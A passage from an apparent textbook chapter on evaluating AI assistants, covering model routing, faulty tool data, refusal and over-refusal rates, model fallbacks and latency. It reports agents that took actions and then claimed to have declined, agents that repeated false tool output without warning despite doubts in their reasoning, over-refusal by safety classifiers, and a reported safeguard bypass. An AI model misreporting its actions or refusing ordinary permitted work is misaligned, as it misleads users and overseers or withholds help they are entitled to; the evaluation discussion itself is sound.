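| Always the strong model | 920 | £100.00 |
| 300 random questions to the strong model | 836 on average | £37.00 |
| Router sends 300 questions to the strong model | 895 | £37.00 |
| Perfect router | 940 | £22.60 |

The company's router sends the strong model 100 of the 140 questions that only it can answer, along with five that only the cheap model can answer, so it gets 95 more right than the cheap model alone. That is 79% of the strong model's advantage for 37% of its cost. Comparison with the random choice shows that 36 of the 95 extra correct answers come from using the strong model more often. The other 59 come from the router's choice of which questions to send it.

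A perfect router would send each question to the cheapest model that answers it correctly, and to the cheap model when neither can. It would score higher than the strong model because it would also get right the 20 questions that only the cheap model answers correctly. Evaluators can calculate this score only after seeing both models' answers, so a real router may not reach it. The score is also too high if the models' answers vary between attempts, since the cheap model may have gotten some of those 20 right by luck. The table leaves out the cost of running the router, which a real comparison should include.

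A good router can still break. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an "autoswitcher" to choose a version of the model for each prompt. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four versions, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post that the autoswitcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

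Altman also promised to adjust how the system chose between models and to show users more clearly which one was answering. This suggests that the router's choices needed work even when it was running. He gave no figures for misrouted prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disappointment came from the outage. Like the Claude Code faults, the router fault would not have shown up in tests that named a particular model through the API.

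Safety rules can also change which model answers. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passed some flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, flagged requests were refused unless the evaluator had turned on this fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the two models together. A company testing a deployed assistant should measure them together and report how often the switch occurs.

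### When a tool is down

A router that chooses between tools has to detect when one stops working. In *RATED*, Chen and Liao (2026) simulated such failures in a catalogue of 5,172 tools by permanently disabling 30% of the tools that the test questions required. After the failures began, their system, which learns from each failed call, chose a broken tool 2.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for an older retrieval system.

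That contrast overstates the new system's advantage, because the older one was poor at finding the right tool even when everything worked. A fairer comparison is with Chen and Liao's own system without the feedback from failed calls, which chose a broken tool 19.4% of the time. A much simpler rule, trying up to three tools for each request, found a working and correct tool slightly more often than the full system (82.9% against 82.1%), though it can mean more calls. The simple rule may be enough for a small assistant with a few tools.

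### When a tool returns the wrong data

A broken tool usually reports an error, but wrong data is harder to handle because the call appears to succeed. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools and altered what the tools returned. In the first test, a program rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions to support a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In the second, another model supplied summaries of documents, with one main claim replaced. In the third, the agent ran code to solve arithmetic problems, and the researchers changed every number in the output.

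| Tool | False result appeared in the final answer | Same, for items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying, since following a search result is sensible when the model doesn't know the answer. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time. Newer and larger models were misled somewhat less often. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible false answer about half the time.

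Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result contained a warning, so users would seldom have known that anything was wrong. Yet the models' written reasoning often showed signs of doubt. In the arithmetic cases where two versions of Qwen reported the false number, their reasoning had mentioned the correct one 64% and 73% of the time. This is another reason to review every step, because the final answer usually doesn't show that doubt.

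Yang and colleagues found that six models repeated false arithmetic output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but 1.8% of the time when the same output came from the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to use, so the source of the data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test that pastes false data into a prompt could make an assistant look much safer than it is.

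These percentages are not estimates of how often assistants mislead people, because the researchers deliberately supplied false data, and real search engines rarely give the same false answer on every page. Checking was also unusually difficult, since running the code again produced another altered number and the agents that received summaries never saw the original documents. A model can reasonably favor several agreeing search results over its own memory, even when its memory is right.

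Instructions to be more careful helped a little. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the rate at which they adopted false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare the results with their own knowledge reduced the rate to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%.

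Whether checking again helps an assistant depends largely on what it finds. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) studied this with small data tables that contained the correct information throughout, altering only what the tool returned. For example, if a question asked which shop had the highest revenue, the tool might return the right amount with the wrong shop's name. In 118 tasks, these changes lowered an OpenAI model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the model.

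The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt. When they had altered only the first result, starting again raised its success rate from 89% to 100%. When explicitly told to verify its first answer, the model succeeded only 90% of the time. That figure may understate how well verification works, because on a sample of 20 tasks the automatic scorer rated the method at 80%, while human graders rated it at 100%.

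A separate test, with 24 tasks from public data each run twice, shows more clearly that the second attempt's success depended on the second lookup returning correct data. When it did, a fresh start succeeded 48 times out of 48 and a review of the first answer succeeded 47 times. When the second lookup returned the same false data, both methods failed every time. An evaluator who only counts how often an assistant checks its work would give it equal credit in both cases.

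Tao and Yin's main tables had at most 12 rows, so their results may not apply to a large company database. The alterations in both studies were also artificial. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for faults that already existed in 15 scientific tools, mostly biological databases. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or unclear information without any warning. The most common problem was missing data. In the paper's example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records".

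Most of these faults had little to do with the language model. Singh and colleagues traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the software that connects those interfaces to the agent. Replacing the model would not restore a field that the connecting software had deleted. In a few cases, the agent added its own errors, such as treating a statistical score as a general measure of confidence.

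The audit is better evidence of where to look for tool failures than of how often they happen. The 91 faults came from 198 test cases, but 46% is not a typical failure rate, because the researchers built the cases around problems they suspected from documentation and bug reports, and their agent ran on a small, fast model.

The rail company could run both kinds of test on a copy of its systems. It could compare the data that reaches the model with the full record in the claims system to find missing fields and shortened lists. It could then alter an arrival time and see whether the assistant notices the conflict, what it tells the passenger and whether it files a claim for the wrong amount. The second lookup should return the correct time in some of these tests and repeat the false one in others. When the false time is repeated, the best possible result is that the assistant tells the passenger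 about the conflict and does not submit the claim.

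## Whether the assistant refuses the right requests

An assistant that holds back a claim because it has two conflicting arrival times is right to decline the request. If it held back every claim, it would never file a wrong one, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore have to agree on what counts as a refusal, then look both for requests the assistant wrongly refused and for requests it wrongly carried out.

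### Reasons and forms

The rail assistant could have four kinds of reason to decline.

| Reason | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | "Help me claim for a journey I didn't make" | Decline and say why |
| The request is outside the product's scope | "Which mortgage should I get?" | Explain that the assistant only handles rail travel |
| Nobody can answer, or the question has a false premise | "How late will the 8:15 be next Tuesday?" | Say that nobody knows yet, and offer the train's recent record |
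| A tool or permission is missing | "Cancel my colleague's ticket" | Explain that only the buyer can cancel it |

Refusals also take several forms. A full refusal gives the passenger no help, though it may give a reason. A partial answer might explain the refund rules but leave the passenger to file the claim. A clarifying question, such as "Which of your two journeys do you mean?", postpones the decision. An answer without substance, such as "Refunds depend on several factors, so please check our website", looks like a reply but doesn't help. In a silent hand-over, a weaker model answers instead of the one the user chose, and nobody tells the user.

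The easiest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", but this misclassifies many replies. "I'm sorry your train was late. You are due £20" would count as a refusal, as would a useful partial answer that began "I can't submit the claim myself". Answers without substance and silent hand-overs contain no such phrases, so they would count as ordinary answers, as would most clarifying questions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports assistants that carried out an action and then wrote that they had declined to. A grader has to read the whole reply alongside the request, and check the log for actions and hand-overs.

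### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the rail assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which it should answer 950 and decline 50.

| | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Should decline | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All messages | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The over-refusal rate is the share of requests the assistant declined among those it should have answered, here 38/950, or 4%. The under-refusal rate is the share it answered among those it should have declined, here 10/50, or 20%. As with decisions about when to search, the overall score is a poor summary, because this assistant scores 95.2% and one that never declined would score 95%.

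Almost half of the 78 refusals were mistakes, but the assistant also failed to refuse one in five of the requests it should have declined. An engineer who read only the refusals would miss those requests and might conclude that the assistant was much too cautious.

Partial answers and clarifying questions aren't clearly refusals or full answers, so evaluators need a rule for them before grading starts. A clarifying question is a good way to decline a request that lacks a necessary detail, but a poor response if the user has already given that detail.

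### Harmless requests that look harmful

A test with only harmful requests gives a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything, so evaluators add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The rail company might pair "How do I make a fake ticket?" with "What should I do if an inspector thinks my ticket is fake?" An assistant that answers everything and a filter that blocks any question containing "fake" and "ticket" would each get one of the two wrong.

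XSTest, published in 2023, made this approach popular with questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench later used language models to produce many more questions like these. Both found that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports both kinds of mistake, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested its models through the API without a system prompt, and again in the configuration of its chat product, claude.ai.

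| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

With the chat product's system prompt, Fable 5's rate of unsafe responses fell from 3.1% to 1.5%, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 0.01% to about 0.5%. An evaluator who tested only the API would have missed almost all of these refusals.

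Better models can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, reports high rates of safe responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 while also refusing more legitimate ones.

Anthropic wrote the requests and ran the tests itself, and the harmless requests concern sensitive subjects in its usage policy. The 0.01% refusal rate on those requests is therefore a poor guide to how often a biologist or a security engineer will run into a safeguard. Fable 5 could also hand requests over to a weaker model during the tests, and harmless requests that the weaker model answered were presumably not counted as refusals.

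### What a declined question costs

Most refusals happen because the assistant has low confidence in its answer, not because the request is harmful. The company has to decide how high that confidence should be before the assistant replies.

| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 950 | 855 | 95 | 50 | 90% |
| Assistant B | 700 | 679 | 21 | 300 | 97% |

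The share of questions answered is called coverage, and here it is 95% for A and 70% for B. B is more accurate when it answers, but A gives 176 more correct answers and 74 more wrong ones. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and a declined question counts as zero, the scores are:

A = 855 − 95*c*

B = 679 − 21*c*

B scores higher than A when 74*c* is greater than 176, which means that one wrong answer does more harm than about 2.4 correct answers are worth. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, A wins by 665 to 637, and with a penalty of 3 points, B wins by 616 to 570.

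The same calculation works for a single question. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being right, answering gains *p* points on average and loses *c*(1 − *p*), so it should answer when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer loses 2.4 points, the threshold is about 70%, and if it loses nine, the threshold is 90%. The rail company might set a low threshold for questions about station cafés and a high one for questions about step-free access, since a wrong answer about access could strand a wheelchair user on a platform.

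Declining a question usually has a downside too, however. Suppose B sends 300 passengers to a telephone queue, A sends 50, and each call loses a fifth of the points that a correct answer earns. B is then the better choice only if a wrong answer loses more than about 3.1 points. The comparison also depends on whether the assistant can tell which answers are doubtful. If B declined questions at random, it would be a poor choice, because it would give fewer correct answers without becoming more accurate.

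Many models behave more like A, including those tested on CitizenQuery-UK, which hardly ever declined.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others omitted necessary details, rested on false premises, depended on opinion or required newer information than the model had. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training covered.

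Ignorance may not be the whole explanation. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to tell the user when it isn't. The agents that received false arithmetic results behaved similarly, noting the right number in their reasoning and then reporting the wrong one. If this is the main reason models answer when they shouldn't, developers may be able to improve abstention without teaching them any new facts.

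The models in both papers are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. The result about reasoning is still a reason to retest abstention after every model upgrade, because an upgrade that improves answers to ordinary questions could make the assistant worse at recognising impossible ones.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

When an assistant can act, failing to abstain can do more than produce a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain to test whether agents abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated systems. The agent can complete the first task in each pair. The second task changes one thing, such as a detail in the instructions, a record or a tool, so that going ahead would be wrong. In some pairs the problem is visible from the start, for example because the agent lacks a necessary tool. In others it appears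 only during the work, when a tool fails or two records disagree.

An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the ordinary version and declines the altered one, by refusing or asking for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. The pairing therefore exposes an agent that does nothing, which a database check alone can miss.

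The team tested 17 models. A program checked whether the agent had taken any action it shouldn't have, and GPT-5.4 judged its final reply.

| Model | Went ahead correctly | Declined correctly | Passed both halves of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

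Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.4% of pairs and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. The other 13 models passed fewer than half, with GPT-4o lowest at 33.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score but opposite weaknesses, so a company choosing between them should compare their scores on each half of the pairs.

Models that were better at completing tasks were not generally better at declining when they should. If the two abilities were unrelated, the average model would pass about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), close to the actual 45.7%. Liu and colleagues also report that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but declined less well. The evidence for progress at Google is weak because the test included only two Gemini models, and the 22-point gain is the difference between the smaller Flash and the larger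 Pro.

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average. They did worst when evidence conflicted (28%) or instructions contradicted each other (33%). In the pairs testing contradictory instructions, they correctly went ahead with 90% of the ordinary versions but declined only 41% of the altered ones. They were no more careful when the task would change something, such as by sending an email, than when it only required a report.

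The replies to the altered tasks fell into four groups:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 19.7%, it neither held back nor warned the user.
- In 17.8%, it took no wrong action but didn't explain that it was declining.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have declined.

The last group is small but particularly harmful because the user has no reason to look for the damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the altered tasks that involved an action. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of it.

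These percentages don't predict how often an agent will cause trouble in ordinary use, because half the tasks contained a deliberate problem. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance. A language model wrote both the tasks and the simulated systems, but three people reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. Counting silent stops as failures is strict, but the ranking barely changed when Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for them in a second analysis.

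The rail company could build similar pairs from its own claims, with the claims tool working in one version and offline in the other. The assistant should file the claim if the tool works. If the tool is offline, it should explain the problem and give the passenger the 28-day deadline.

### When a weaker model takes over

A switch between models, such as from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, is harder to count because the user still gets an answer. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each request and triggered the switch. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that users would see a notice.

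An average over all sessions is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, so a biologist might have encountered the hand-over all day while a novelist never saw it. Results could also depend heavily on how evaluators scored these requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when flagged questions counted as failures. About 40% of the correct answers in the higher score therefore came from the weaker model. On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed the score by only 0.22 points.

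A tester can calculate the score both ways only if the log shows which model answered. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes several ways to get this wrong. The API returns a success code for a blocked request, so a monitor that checks only for error codes will miss it. Once a conversation has moved to Opus 4.8, later replies can come directly from that model without a new marker. A dashboard that uses the model the company requested would count those replies as Fable 5's.

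| What to log for each reply | Why evaluators need it |
|---|---|
| The model requested and the model that answered | To avoid crediting one model with another's work |
| Whether a classifier or the model itself declined | To know which of them to adjust |
| The subject that triggered the classifier | To find groups of users with many false alarms |
| Whether an earlier message caused the switch | To count replies later in the conversation |
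| Whether the user saw a notice | To separate open hand-overs from silent ones |

With this information, evaluators can report what share of requests the chosen model answered, what share the weaker model answered, and what share neither answered. They can then have people label a sample of the flagged requests to estimate how many were harmless.

Evaluators can't use logs to detect a safeguard that leaves no trace. Fable 5 originally had one for requests about developing frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but less effectively. Ready, a software developer who trains small models for a travel website, objected that a customer who got bad advice couldn't tell whether the model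 had made a mistake or the company had limited it. The company had put the share of developers affected at 0.03%, but outsiders couldn't check that figure.

Researchers also complained that hidden limits could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised (WinBuzzer, 2026). Two days after the launch, the company replaced the hidden limits with a visible hand-over and recorded the change in the system card. The objection was sound, because an evaluator can correct for a disclosed hand-over but cannot tell a deliberate, hidden reduction in quality from an ordinary mistake.

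Users of Claude's apps now see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also read files, search results and other material the user didn't type. An evaluator who saved only the user's messages might therefore be unable to reproduce a block. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from either model.

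### How much over-refusal to accept

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) openly defends some over-refusal as a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to make the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous one. With this margin, someone who gets slightly past the limit will also usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

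The argument depends on how rare and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would block 9,999 harmless requests, about 101 for every dangerous one it blocks. That could be justified if the danger is a biological weapon. The false alarms also do much less harm if another model answers the user instead. If that answer is 90% as useful as the original, 101 false alarms do about as much harm as ten complete refusals of harmless requests.

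Critics can reply that blocks hinder particular people, including security staff and biologists whose work is meant to prevent the same harms. A block also achieves little if the blocked help is easy to get elsewhere. For example, Anthropic reports that in June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones, and described the work as routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company was under unusual pressure because the US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of a report of the bypass.

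Some of the early over-refusal turned out to be avoidable. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. The original setting may not have been a mistake, since the company may have needed two months of real use to learn which requests were safe, but the update shows that caution at launch placed a heavy burden on people with ordinary health questions. In September, the company still chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, although it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

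This argument doesn't apply to the rail company's payment-fraud filter. In the earlier example, a missed false claim loses the company at most £40, and the claims system can check the journey before paying. Blocking 101 honest passengers to stop one such claim would cost the company far more in telephone calls and lost goodwill than it saved.

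## How long the user waits

Every search, lookup and safety check adds to the time a user waits for a reply, which is called latency. Describing latency takes more than one number, because an assistant that starts its reply sooner doesn't always finish sooner.

### Three measures of the wait

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The time to first text runs from the moment the user sends a message until the reply starts to appear. The time between pieces is the average gap between tokens after that. The time to the complete answer runs until the last token. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), a study of the software that runs language models, gives formulas for the first two:

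time to first token = arrival of the first token − moment of sending

time per output token = (arrival of the last token − arrival of the first) / (number of tokens − 1)

If the first of 121 tokens arrives after 3 seconds and the last after 7, the average gap is 4/120, or 0.033 seconds.

Testers must decide what counts as the first token. Some systems send a blank one before any words, and IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, requires testers to state whether they count it. Reasoning models may produce many tokens that the user never sees, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) measures the time to the first visible token separately. A company could also shorten its time to first text by immediately displaying "Looking into that for you", so testers should time the first words of the actual answer.

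The average gap between tokens can also mislead. *PolyServe* (2025) notes that a provider may hold tokens back and release them together, which looks like a stall to the user. An assistant that paused for three seconds and then released 90 tokens at once would have the same average gap as one that wrote them steadily over those three seconds, so evaluators should also report the longest pause.

### Where the time goes

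In this invented timeline, the rail assistant drafts an answer to the question about the 47-minute delay. The safety filter checks the finished draft before the passenger sees any of it.

| Step | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| The message travels from the phone to the server | 0.0 s | 0.2 s |
| The router detects a question and an action | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| The search finds the delay rules | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
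| A tool call fetches the train's arrival time | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| A tool call fetches the ticket price | 1.7 s | 2.1 s |
| The model reads this material and produces its first token | 2.1 s | 3.0 s |
| The model writes the rest of the reply | 3.0 s | 7.0 s |
| The safety filter checks the draft | 7.0 s | 7.6 s |
| The reply travels to the phone and appears | 7.6 s | 7.9 s |

The passenger sees nothing for 7.9 seconds and then sees the whole reply, so the time to first text equals the time to the complete answer. The company could shorten the wait by 0.9 seconds by running the search and the two tool calls at the same time, since none of them depends on the others' results.

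A clock on the server would start at 0.2 seconds, stop at 7.6 and record 7.4, leaving out half a second of the user's wait. On a train with a poor signal, the omitted time could grow to several seconds without changing the server's figure.

The way a chat window displays replies can add seconds to the user's wait. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) tested a chat window that researchers embed in online experiments. It used automated browsers to record when replies appeared on screen and compared the results with direct calls to the model providers. The median time until the first text appeared was at most 0.6 seconds longer in the chat window for GPT-5.1 and 2.2 seconds longer for a DeepSeek model. But complete replies took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear, mostly because an animation revealed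 one character every 20 milliseconds, a delay that the provider's logs would not show.

### Why averages hide slow answers

Suppose that 940 of 1,000 passengers wait 5 seconds, 40 wait 20 seconds and 20 wait 60 seconds. The average of 6.7 seconds sounds acceptable, but no passenger waited that exact time. Percentiles are more informative. Half of all waits are no longer than the median, here 5 seconds. The 95th percentile, which 95% of waits don't exceed, is 20 seconds, and the 99th is 60 seconds.

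Real waits can be just as uneven. In the Simple Chat tests, when the window showed replies as they arrived, the median wait for the first text was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, but the 95th percentile reached 20.3 seconds in the worst condition.

Slow cases become more common as an assistant makes more calls to other software. The rail assistant makes six in the timeline, to the router, the search engine, two databases, the model and the filter. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one is slow is:

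1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%

A delay that each team sees once in 100 calls therefore affects about one passenger in 17. With 33 calls, the most that a τ-Banking task needs, it would affect 28% of users. To keep the share of affected rail passengers at 1%, each call could be slow only about 0.17% of the time. Slow calls can cluster, as failures do, so evaluators should also time whole requests.

### Requests that never finish

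Some requests have no completion time because the system gives up or the user leaves. Excluding these requests makes the assistant look faster than it is. Suppose the rail assistant answers 940 of 1,000 messages and gives up on the other 60 after 30 seconds. The 95th percentile might be 12 seconds for the answered messages, but it is at least 30 seconds for all messages, because 6% of them ran that long without an answer. If evaluators counted only answered messages, the company could improve its figures by making the assistant give up sooner.

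If a passenger closes the app after waiting 15 seconds for an answer, the full wait would have been longer, but nobody knows by how much. It would be wrong to record this as a 15-second answer or to delete it. Evaluators can report the share of users who left and how long they had waited. They can also count a request as a failure if the user was still waiting when a set time limit passed. People who leave within a second or two may have changed their minds.

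Engineers use a related measure called goodput. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the number of requests per second that a system completes within set limits on waiting time.

### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes a continuous public test of model speed, which the company revised on November 3, 2026. Every six hours, the company sends the same tasks to each provider's API while keeping the service busy with several requests at once. The tasks include single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, as well as longer tasks with tools. The main measure of waiting is the time to the first answer token, which includes any time the model spends reasoning. The company also tests through independent accounts to check that providers aren't giving its own account faster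 service.

A request that times out counts as a speed of zero. But the published speed is calculated from each run's median, which a few zeros hardly change, so readers also need to check the separate error rate. Medians also don't show how slow the slowest cases are. All the tests run from one Google data centre region in the United States, and they measure only the model provider's part of the wait, not the time added by the rail company's router, searches or filter.

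### Speed and accuracy together

Developers can often shorten the wait by using a smaller model, less reasoning or fewer searches, but each change can also affect how often the answer is right. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis lists the shortest wait for the first answer token, 2.27 seconds, at the lowest reasoning setting. The model scored best on the Artificial Analysis index at the second-highest setting and produced the most tokens per second at the highest. A buyer who compared only tokens per second would pick the highest setting, where the model does a lot of reasoning before it answers.

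When an assistant searches, the user waits for the search and then for the model to process the results. The research group Epoch AI measured how long four models took to produce their first token with reasoning switched off. As prompts got longer, the wait grew almost linearly for the Claude models and more steeply for the GPT models.

One fair way to compare systems is to set a time limit and count the correct answers that arrive within it, treating late answers as failures. In a hypothetical test, the rail company tries three settings on its 200 messages.

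| Setting | Correct within 5 s | Correct within 10 s | Correct within 30 s | Correct with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 78% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Standard | 20% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Thorough | 0% | 6% | 90% | 93% |

Each setting beats the others at one of the three time limits. A passenger running for a train needs the platform number within five seconds, while one claiming a refund can probably wait for 30. The company should therefore choose the limit based on what passengers need, before it sees the results. It might also have the router choose different settings for different questions.

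Hardware tests also use fixed limits. In its interactive test with the model DeepSeek-R1, the industry group MLCommons (2026) requires a 99th percentile of at most 1.5 seconds to the first token and at most 15 milliseconds per token after that. Companies compete on how many requests their machines can handle within those limits.

### Showing text before it is finished

Streaming means showing text as the model writes it. If the rail assistant streamed its reply without waiting for the safety filter, the first words would appear after 3.3 seconds instead of 7.9. The total time would hardly change, but the passenger could start reading sooner.

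However, some checks need the finished answer. If the model wrote "You are due a full refund of £40" at the start, the passenger would have about four seconds to read it before the filter received the complete draft. Deleting the sentence afterwards would confuse the passenger, who might already have taken a screenshot.

A compromise is to check each sentence before releasing it. If the first sentence took one second to write and 0.2 seconds to check, it would appear after 4.5 seconds. This check could catch another customer's personal data or a wrong amount, but not a missing deadline, because the next sentence might include it. Answers about timetables could reasonably stream while those about money wait for the full check. Streamed text can also cause problems for people who use screen readers, which read the display aloud.

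### How people react to waiting

People dislike even short delays in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 54 people each talked to nine characters in virtual reality. For each person, three characters replied after 1.5 seconds, three after 4 and three after 6.5. One of the fastest characters was the favourite of 31 people, and one of the slowest was the least favourite of 33. If speed had made no difference, each number would have been about 18. Having the character say something like "Hmm, let's see" made the longer waits feel shorter, though it did not significantly improve the character's perceived competence. A loading icon with a sound had no significant benefit.

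The results for text are less simple. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults were given three writing or advice tasks to do with a chatbot. The first text appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest streamed at the same speed for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). They also found the answers somewhat more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no significant effect on trust or on how many prompts people sent.

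The researchers suggest that some products might deliberately slow their replies. A difference of a third of a point is weak support for that, particularly since the participants were paid to finish the tasks and had little reason to leave. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose actual waits were too far above the assigned ones, which makes it less certain that the groups are comparable.

Field data in *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) suggest that people respond to seeing the text unfold, and that extra waiting doesn't help. The data come from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Stored answers typically appeared in 0.3 seconds, while new ones streamed over several seconds. The 265 texts that received votes both ways won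 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters were also more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once.

Anyone who uses votes or ratings to measure accuracy should therefore show every answer the same way. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary assistant, which shows one answer at a time. A stored answer lost about twice as many thumbs-up when the answer beside it was still streaming as when both appeared at once.

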